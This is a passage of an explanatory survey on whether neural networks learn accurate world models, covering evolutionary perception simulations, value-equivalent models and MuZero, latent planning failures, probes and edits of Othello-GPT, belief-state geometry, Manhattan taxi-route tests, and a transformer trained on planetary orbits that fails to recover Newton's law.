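Martínez makes a similar argument in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), using a model based on bark beetles, some of which choose trees by both smell and bark colour. In the model, the beetle's sense of smell sorts odours on a scale from 0 to 1 into four signals. The best odour is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones, and the beetle can see which colour a tree is. If the signals preserve the order of the odours, the beetle can choose the lowest signal on dark trees and the highest on light trees, which scores 0.66 on average. The best alternative scores 0.44.

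With only one kind of tree, Martínez's rebuilt version of Hoffman's model gives the opposite result, with 0.67 for signals that follow the payoff and 0.48 for signals that preserve order. The gap is partly due to a rule that the creature must always choose the highest-ranked signal available. With just three ordered signals, divided at 0.35 and 0.65, a creature that could prefer the middle one would earn about 0.62, so preserving order is much less of a handicap when the creature can choose which quantity it prefers.

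In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) simulated evolution to test how varied goals affect perception. They give the example of a frog that needs moderately salty pools for its eggs but finds the best food in fresh water. In the simulations, each creature sorted eleven quantities of a resource into two colours and used the same colours for every task. Berke and colleagues counted its perception as truthful if every quantity in one colour was smaller than every quantity in the other, which is true of only about 1 per cent of possible colourings. Creatures that scored higher on the tasks had more offspring, with occasional random mutations, over 1,500 generations.

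With one task, 8 per cent of the simulations ended with a truthful type as the most common. That share rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. These results somewhat overstate how many tasks are needed, because many of the randomly generated tasks resembled each other. When Berke and colleagues chose two very different tasks, truthful perception won every time.

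The result holds only if perception stays the same when the goal changes. Berke and colleagues believe this is true of human vision, but acknowledge that the claim is controversial. Similar quantities must also have similar payoffs, and there must be more tasks than dimensions the creature can perceive, because otherwise it could devote one dimension to each task. Berke and colleagues suggest that interface theory may still be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles.

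In simulations by Berke and colleagues, varied goals made the winning creatures' perception truthful about order. The creatures could tell less from more but nothing else, so their perception still left out nearly all the detail. The researchers' conclusion that humans "perceive the world as it is" goes well beyond what these simulations can support.

Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, add environmental changes to Hoffman's model and find that partly accurate perception then does better. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that perception tuned to fitness beats accurate perception only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. An animal with limbs can move in a huge number of ways, and almost all of them require knowing where nearby things are. If Worden is right, evolution should distort the perception of space less than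 the perception of most other things.

### When less information is better

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examines every way of grouping four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the task is to name the first digit. Grouping 00 with 01, and 10 with 11, keeps one bit of information about the state and allows a perfect score. Merging only 00 with 10 keeps more information, 1.5 bits on average, but the best possible score is 75 per cent because 00 and 10 have different first digits.

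The smaller representation allows a higher score here because it keeps a distinction that the larger one has lost. Adding distinctions without removing any cannot lower the best possible score, because an agent can ignore them. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 135 such comparisons across three tasks and found that the finer representation allowed a higher score in 90 and an equal score in 45.

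Optimisation therefore favours leaving things out only if detail uses up resources or space is limited, as it was for the creature with two percepts. Suppose an agent has to name the first digit half the time and the second digit the other half, and always knows which. Keeping all four states separate takes two bits and scores 100 per cent. Keeping only the first digit takes one bit and scores 75 per cent. The extra bit is worth having if the resources it uses are worth less than a quarter of a perfect score. If the agent only ever has to name the first digit, the extra bit doesn't raise the score, so it isn't worth any resources.

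### Models that only need to get values right

Engineers sometimes design models to leave things out. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Many planning methods start with a guess of every state's value and improve it through repeated updates. For a given policy, the updated value of a state is

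expected next reward + γ × expected value of the next state,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the future counts.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same updates for every policy in a chosen set and every value function in another. A value function assigns a number to every state. If a planner uses only those policies and functions, it doesn't matter which of the two models it has.

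For example, suppose the robot on the line of five positions tries to move right from position 3 and its wheels slip one time in ten. If the only value function in the set gives positions 3 and 4 the same value, a model in which the wheels always slip is as good for this move as one in which they never do. If the set also includes a function that gives position 4 a value of 1 and every other position 0, the update depends on the probability of reaching position 4, so every acceptable model must set that probability to 0.9.

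A model assigns a probability to each of the five positions where a move might end. These must add up to 1, so only four can vary freely. Each value function can add one independent equation, so four suitable functions determine all the probabilities. If the policies together also cover every action in every state, only the true model is acceptable. Adding policies or value functions can rule out other models but never the true one. As in the theorem on agents with many goals, the model has to be accurate because it is used in varied ways.

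When the sets are small, a much simpler model may be just as useful as the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove that ordinary training to predict the next state can miss such a model even when the network could represent it. For example, a delivery robot's network may be too small to predict both a flickering shop sign and a patch of ice on its route. The sign changes every second, so learning its pattern may lower the loss more than predicting the ice, but only the ice affects the deliveries.

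### What MuZero's model gets wrong

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead using the real rules of the game. MuZero instead learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own likely moves, but is not trained to predict what the board will look like.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether such a model is value equivalent. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted near-term rewards almost perfectly, but their errors grew for predictions further ahead, even when the agents behaved as usual. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that an agent rarely took. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate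 estimates of the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later. Doing more search with an early model would therefore have been a poor way to discover those policies.

MuZero normally concentrates its search on moves that its learned policy already favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the guidance, planning improved on the learned policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though much less than it could have with a perfect model, and brought no improvement in Breakout. The learned policy seems to have both directed the search towards promising moves and kept it where the model was reliable.

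Value equivalence allows a model to leave out only what makes no difference to the plans it has to evaluate, so it doesn't allow these failures. MuZero's model was wrong about plans that a thorough search would have to evaluate, because the agent had little experience of them. The study covers only three fairly simple tasks, but it shows that training a model to predict values doesn't guarantee value equivalence.

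### Why accurate predictions can lead to bad plans

More recent work has found a similar problem in models that predict future states. A latent world model encodes camera images in a compact form and predicts how the encoding will change. A planner then tests many sequences of actions inside the model and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost, which is usually the distance between the encodings of the predicted final state and the goal. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training rewards the model for matching recorded futures, while planning depends on ranking possible futures correctly, including many that would follow from actions nobody has tried.

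*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the planner's regret is at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. If predictions can be wrong by up to 1, for example, plans with true costs of 3 and 5 could both have a predicted cost of 4. The planner could then choose the worse plan, with a regret of 5 − 3 = 2.

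The average prediction error gives no such guarantee, because researchers measure it on recorded behaviour and the planner also considers plans that lead to states outside the recorded data. A model can predict all the recorded data perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about those states. If the planner visits only states that occur in the data, the average error does limit the errors it will meet, but this limit weakens as the planner spends more time in states that are rare in the data.

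Planners leave familiar states partly because they try so many sequences of actions. Some of these include moves that no competent operator would make, whereas recordings often show competent behaviour. Errors also accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one.

The planner's search for the plan with the best score makes this worse. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, none of which would work, and the model correctly predicts that 999 will fail but wrongly predicts that the last one will reach the goal. The planner will choose that last plan. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) identifies the same risk, though it doesn't claim that every optimised plan leaves the training data.

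For two simulated tasks, moving between two rooms and pushing a block, You and colleagues also trained latent world models. Three training runs on the pushing task differed only in their random seeds and had nearly the same prediction errors, but their success rates were 84, 78 and 92 per cent. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was only 0.024, while a measure of accuracy on the states that the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. In one run, the saved version with the lowest prediction error succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and the previous saved version succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

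These figures are rough because there were only three runs for each combination of task and training method. The theorem shows only that low average error doesn't guarantee good plans, not that the two are generally unrelated. You et al. suggest collecting data on the unfamiliar states or penalising plans that lead to them. MuZero's learned policy seems to discourage such plans as a side effect.

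### When the predictions aren't the problem

A planner can also fail because it measures progress badly. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a latent world model on the two-room task and found that its predictions stayed useful for much longer than the planner needed. The problem was that the distance between encodings stopped rising once the true distance reached about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could look like progress. Across four saved versions of the model, performance on long routes got worse as one-step prediction improved.

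*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) found that replacing the learned predictor with a perfect one slightly lowered the success rate on the two-room task. It tentatively suggests that the flawed distance measure sometimes favoured staying put, and that errors in the learned predictor happened to make moving forward look better.

The theorem by You and colleagues can't detect this kind of failure, because it measures both the predicted and the true cost as distances between encodings. A model may predict every encoding correctly and still give the planner no usable measure of how far away the goal is. However, Singh found that the cost that worked best for planning was not the most accurate one, and that it had learned which places could be reached rather than which were nearby. Points on opposite sides of a wall, for example, may be close together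 but a long way apart on foot.

The planner may also cause failures. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model, cost function and computing budget. In tests on four world models, changing only the planner raised the success rate in ten of thirteen settings, but the improvement was statistically clear on only one task, a maze. A low success rate alone therefore does not show that a model has left out something important.

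## Do sequence predictors track the hidden state behind their data?

Task performance is weak evidence of what a network has learned to represent, so researchers also examine the network's internals. They have done this most thoroughly with sequence predictors, which are trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. The training data may contain millions of chess moves, letters or street directions, but not the board, the process that generated the letters or the layout of the city.

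### Reading and editing a network's activity

Suppose a network predicts the moves of the robot on the line of five positions, this time without lamps, and an engineer wants to know whether the network tracks the robot's position. At each step, the network's internal activity is a list of numbers. She records this list and the robot's true position for thousands of steps, and fits a probe that predicts the position from the numbers. She then tests the probe on steps she didn't use for fitting. For each position, a linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network and can pick up much more complicated patterns.

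A probe may score highly only because the answer is easy to predict from the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore compares probe scores with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. If the floor is 0.6, the ceiling is 1 and the probe scores 0.7, the probe achieves only a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor.

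A probe that scores far above the floor does not show that the network uses the information. When the lamps are present, the network needs only them to predict the next move. If it also kept a count of the robot's moves, a probe could read the position perfectly from that count, even though the count might not affect any prediction.

The engineer can test whether the network uses the information the probe reads by editing the network's activity. When the robot is at position 3, she changes the numbers until the probe reads position 5, then lets the network finish its calculation. If the network stops predicting moves to the right, it was using that information. If its predictions don't change, the network may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

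### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out who owns each disc requires tracking every colour change.

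Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network received no information about the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

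They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, while the best nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, was at first unimpressed by this, because a powerful enough probe could itself work out the board from a record of the moves. A control experiment partly answers her objection. The same kind of nonlinear probe misclassified a quarter of squares when used on an untrained network, even though that network also preserves some information about the moves.

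The earlier linear probes failed because they classified squares by the colour of the piece. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead used the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and its linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. These categories suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players in turn and the same rule applies to each.

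Garg's floor is the score of a predictor that uses the placement of every disc but ignores flips. In the black-and-white version, that predictor gets 80 per cent of squares right. The linear probe for colours scored 74 per cent, so it showed nothing beyond placement. For "mine" and "yours" the floor is 81 per cent, and the linear probe recovers 92 per cent of the gap between that and a perfect score. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board even from an Othello network with a single layer, so the network may not need many steps of calculation to get a good estimate.

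Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity step by step until the nonlinear probe gave a different colour for one disc. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers from the linear probe to the activity, shifting a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". If the edited board has ten legal moves, the researchers compare them with the network's top ten predictions and count the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The table compares the network's predictions before and after the edit, both judged against the edited board.

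| Edit | Average errors before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, giving a board that can occur | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, giving a board that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The boards that cannot occur in legal play provide the most convincing evidence, because the network could not have stored suitable moves for them during training. However, the edits had to cover several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and the change lasted only when the edit was repeated in later layers.

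*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites similar findings in chess, where editing the pieces that a probe reads from a network shifts the network's predicted moves in the expected direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a compelling example of a language model that updates its representations as the state of affairs changes. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further, citing the Othello work to support the view that large language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the edits support the narrower conclusion that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. Whether that counts as understanding depends on whether understanding requires anything more.

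### A board made of local rules

The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT encodes the current state of the game, but not how it works out that state. In 2024, a group of student researchers found signs that the network combines many local rules, a "bag of heuristics", and has no single short procedure like the disc-flipping rule a person would probably apply after every move. For example, one neuron (a single unit in the network) responds when a player has just played A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may hold a disc that belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it.

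Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on whole layers in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. Trees with at most four questions in a row fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well (an R² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons altogether.

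Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain square legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the positions with the pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees could not capture calculations spread over many neurons, and that other research has found mechanisms for flipping discs that don't consist of local rules.

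The edits show that Othello-GPT encodes the present state of the board, even if it does so with a bag of rules. The bag of rules is a rival explanation only if "world model" means a compact law. Mitchell compares the rules to Ptolemy's astronomy and doubts that the network could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last sixty moves, so, as Nanda and colleagues note, it can't update the board one move at a time as a person would. This may be one reason it uses a collection of rules instead.

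The network doesn't always rely on the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board first became readable with the layer at which the predicted moves were first all correct. From about the thirtieth move of the game, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board at this stage still changed the predictions, with an average of 0.11 errors after the edit compared with 1.99 before. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several methods in parallel.

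*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. This total rises over the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at the 58th move. That is compatible with the 0.01 per cent error rate, which counts only the top prediction, but a program that drew moves at random according to the network's probabilities would break the rules fairly often near the end of the game.

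Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones, and can identify whether a move is illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps nothing or because it is out of turn. Without training a probe, they could detect illegal moves, though not very reliably, from how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one in about 68 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They leave open whether the network uses any of this information.

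### Belief states

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly. Most hidden states can't be worked out exactly from the observations, so an observer can only give each possible state a probability. A belief state is the set of these probabilities, and it is updated after every observation by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation was under that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

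In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a process with three hidden states and three letters. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each, and then produces a letter. State 1 produces A, state 2 produces B and state 3 produces C with probability 0.85, and each state produces each of its other two letters with probability 0.075.

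An observer who starts with no information gives each state a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The process may change state before the second letter, so the probability of state 1 becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the other two states share the rest equally. Suppose the second letter is B.

| State | Probability before seeing B | Probability that it produces B | Product | New probability |
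|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7725 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.1138 | 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.1138 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

The new probabilities are the products divided by their sum, 0.163. State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still affects the probabilities.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one of the three states. Every letter moves the point, and moves all possible points into a smaller region of the triangle. The next letter does the same to those regions, and so on. The belief states for all possible sequences of letters therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

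Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter and then looked for this fractal in its activity, which consisted of 64 numbers at each position. They fitted a linear function from these numbers to the three probabilities, and the plotted results closely matched the predicted fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the function on only a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each input had the wrong one, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the fitting method doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

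This first result is limited in what it can show, because in the three-state process the probabilities of the next letter are enough to work out the whole belief state. Any network that predicts the next letter accurately must therefore contain equivalent information, at least in its output.

A second process is a better test. It produces two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and repeats. After the first digit, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1 either way, so a network could discard the first digit without making a worse prediction at that step. Shai and colleagues found that the transformer kept distinctions like this one, which don't affect the next prediction. Distances between points in the network's activity closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in the next-digit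 probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

### Why predict more than the next item?

A network is trained on its loss at every position in a sequence. The first digit doesn't help to predict the second, but it does help to predict the third, so a network that had lost the first digit would have a higher loss at the third. For a recurrent network, which carries forward only a summary of what it has seen, this argument is a proof. If the network predicts the next item as well as possible at every step, its summary must contain everything in the past that helps to predict any later item.

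The proof doesn't cover transformers, which can look back at the first digit when they need it. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis that their experiments support. The theory also doesn't require the code to be linear. A hand-built transformer predicts the three-digit process perfectly without a linear code for the belief states, so the linear code seems to come from training.

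The experiments show that belief states can be read from the network, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether it computes them by anything like Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a second fractal, with a clearly different shape, partway through the network. At that stage the network has only combined contributions from earlier letters, and each letter's influence fades with distance. Later calculations turn this into the correct belief states. As with Othello, the transformer's design affects how it reaches the answer, even if the result is close to ideal.

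These processes have at most five hidden states. A board game or ordinary language has far more possible states than a network's activations have numbers, so a network would have to compress the belief state. Othello-GPT's internal representation is an example of such compression, because it describes each of the 64 squares separately instead of using a number for every possible board.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

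Probes ask whether a state is readable, and edits ask whether the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the Connect-4 example, ask something else, which is whether the network's predictions depend on the state alone. They derive two tests from a theorem about sequences:

- If two sequences end in the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
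- If two sequences end in different states, the network should allow the continuations that are possible from one state but not the other only where they are possible.

The robot on the line shows why the continuations have to be longer than one step. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so the same moves can follow either sequence. Although positions 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, the robot can move left twice from position 3 but not from position 2.

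Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned each ride into a list of directions, such as "east, north, north". They trained some networks on the shortest routes and others on random walks. In each case the state is the current intersection and the destination. A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn in that continuation a probability above 1 per cent.

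| Measure | Network trained on shortest routes | Network trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same state, same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| True differences between states that the network detects | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
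| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time, and both networks scored very well on the first two measures. But both often failed to treat sequences that lead to the same state alike, and the shortest-route network also missed most of the differences between states. The random-route network passed the same-state test every time when the continuations were one turn long, but only half the time when they were longer.

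Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map that would explain the random-route network's directions. Their program started with the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when the directions required one. Many streets on the resulting map ran in impossible directions or would have needed bridges to cross other streets. The researchers also drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

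For the detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen direction with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. The shortest-route network broke down almost immediately. This is partly a distribution shift, since a detour puts the network on a kind of route it never saw in training. But the other network still completed 97 per cent of its routes when the researchers replaced half of its turns, despite failing the same-state test half the time. That test is strict, because the network fails if it allows even one continuation after one sequence but not after the other, and some of these failures make little difference in practice.

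The same paper applied the tests to two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating the same board alike and at least 0.99 for telling boards apart. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for treating the same board alike, and a few forced moves made most of its games invalid. Strong players choose only some of the legal moves, so the order in which they reached a board may help the second network predict their next move. But this doesn't explain the illegal moves. Together with the taxi results, the comparison suggests that networks learn to track the true state much better from varied data than from skilled but narrow data. This agrees with the theorems on agents with many goals, in which variety also forces a model to be accurate.

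### From small networks to language models

Large language models are harder to test because nobody has a complete list of the states behind ordinary text. Vafa and colleagues used a logic puzzle in which statements gradually determine how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different sets of statements left the same seatings possible, it judged further statements the same way after both sets for only 21 per cent of the states tested. The best of the eight models scored 53 per cent. These models are several generations old. The researchers could test them only by asking questions, so some failures may have been due to the wording. Still, the result shows that a model can solve the puzzles correctly while judging the intermediate steps inconsistently.

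Early evidence in favour came from probes. In 2024, researchers reported that a linear probe could read the coordinates of places from the activity of the language model Llama 2, and concluded that the model represents where places are. Garg later compared the probes' scores with a baseline that uses only the spelling of the names. For places around the world, spelling alone reaches an R² of 0.61, presumably because names from the same region tend to look alike. The probes still closed 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the model contains geographical information that the spelling doesn't. For places within New York City, the baseline is 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest, which is no evidence of a street-level map.

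Garg's results for other probes are just as mixed. Some researchers had reported that language models represent whether a statement is true. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a predictor that uses only the wording scores at least 0.97, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the model represents truth. But probes trained on these statements were also 0.97 accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the predictor based on wording did no better than chance. By contrast, probes for a user's age, gender, education and income level scored no better than a predictor using the words of the conversation. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these facts, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them.

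Two studies from 2026 looked for belief states in more realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on documents whose content depended on a hidden variable with eight possible states. A linear probe on the model's best layer identified the true state 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. The fit to the ideal observer's probabilities for all eight states was moderate, with an R² of 0.49. Comparison models also guessed the current state better than chance, so the fit to the probabilities is more informative than the accuracy. The model seems to track the hidden variable, but with a lot of noise.

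*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model's activity without first planting a structure to find. Its method splits the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and looks for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can be misleading, because features that each respond to a different range of one quantity can also form a triangle without representing a mixture of possibilities. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an editing test, and the paper treats this result as preliminary.

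In early 2025, Mitchell concluded that there was no strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models. The later work gives more reason to think that these models track hidden states, at least roughly. It provides much less evidence about whether they do so using a compact law or a vast number of local rules.

### How the findings could fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the tests as if they measured the same thing. In the Manhattan study, a probe found the intersection 99 per cent of the time in a network that failed the same-state test half the time. Both results can be correct, because the network's activity may contain the right intersection along with other traces of the route, and its predictions may depend on both. A network that uses several methods side by side, as Nanda and colleagues suggest Othello-GPT does, would show the same mismatch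 if the methods sometimes disagreed.

Training data probably explain much of the rest. Othello-GPT trained on random games, which covered a huge variety of positions, and it passed every kind of test. The networks trained on championship games and shortest routes had much narrower data, and they could predict well without treating each state consistently. A language model's training text covers some subjects in many different ways and others in only a few standard phrases, so the model may track the state well in some subjects and poorly in others.

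Researchers could check this explanation by running all the tests on one network. For example, they could take two routes in the taxi network that end at the same intersection but lead to different predictions, and swap only the part of the activity from which the probe reads the intersection. If the predictions stayed different, the cause would have to be something else the network had kept about the route. They could then remove that information and see whether the inconsistencies disappeared. They could also train the same network on increasingly varied routes to see whether its predictions come to depend on the state alone or the old shortcuts remain.

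## Does accurate prediction bring the law behind the data?

A network can keep track of a hidden state without knowing the law that changes it. Astronomy provides the usual example. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse, with the Sun at one of its two foci. An astronomer who fits an ellipse to past observations can forecast a planet's position years ahead. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. The Sun and a planet attract each other with a strength of

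F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the Sun's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

As long as nothing disturbs the planets, ellipses fitted to their orbits and Newton's law give nearly the same forecasts. But suppose the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. An astronomer with only the fitted ellipses would expect a planet on a circular orbit to stay on it. Newton's law implies that the planet would leave and never return, because its speed would be just enough to escape the lighter Sun. The law also applies to falling apples and ocean tides, which the ellipses can't predict.

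Training a network to predict positions rewards only accurate forecasts. Researchers have therefore used planets to test whether a network that forecasts well also learns the gravitational force that moves them, or only the shape of their orbits.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues designed their small invented tasks on the line of five positions for this kind of question, and they call the method an inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine all the other answers, so every learner has to guess the rest, and its guesses show what it tends to assume.

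The researchers first choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. They then generate many small datasets whose answers depend only on that state, train a separate copy of the network on each dataset, and collect the copies' answers to new inputs. Many rules fit each small dataset, so the researchers don't mark individual answers as right or wrong. They look for two patterns across the copies:

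- If two inputs have the same state, each copy should give both the same answer.
- If two inputs have different states, a good share of the copies should give them different answers.

A network that always answers 0 would pass the first check, which tests whether a network is consistent about each position, but fail the second, which tests whether it can tell positions apart. On the line of five positions, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.48 on the first check and 0.68 on the second, where a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative network. A transformer of the same design with no earlier training scored 0.27 and 0.74. Learning to predict moves therefore made the network more consistent about each position but no better at telling positions apart.

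### Orbits without gravity

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and trained a transformer to predict the next bin. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and trained on 20 billion tokens (items in a sequence). Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet stays where it is.

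Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state and compared the network with a program that received the true state. The network's guesses differed greatly from the program's. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical states.

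To test the force directly, they trained the network further on the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly. Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. They then used a program to search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions, running it on five different samples.

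| Sample | Best formula for the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. The task was feasible, because the search recovered the correct law all five times from the predictions of a simple program that received the true state.

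Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But its predictions may have followed no short formula at all. All five samples came from the same trained network, and a search for formulas always returns one, whether or not the predictions follow it. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so in those units the second formula is practically constant, and the third goes up and down so quickly that it is little better than noise. Either way, the network failed to apply Newton's law.

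A planet's orbit also barely depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is proportionally harder to move. A network that predicts only positions can therefore ignore the planet's mass, just as the lamp reader could ignore the robot's exact position. But this coarsening doesn't explain the failure. The training data included two known forces from every test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motions. The search then returned m₁/e^r, which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

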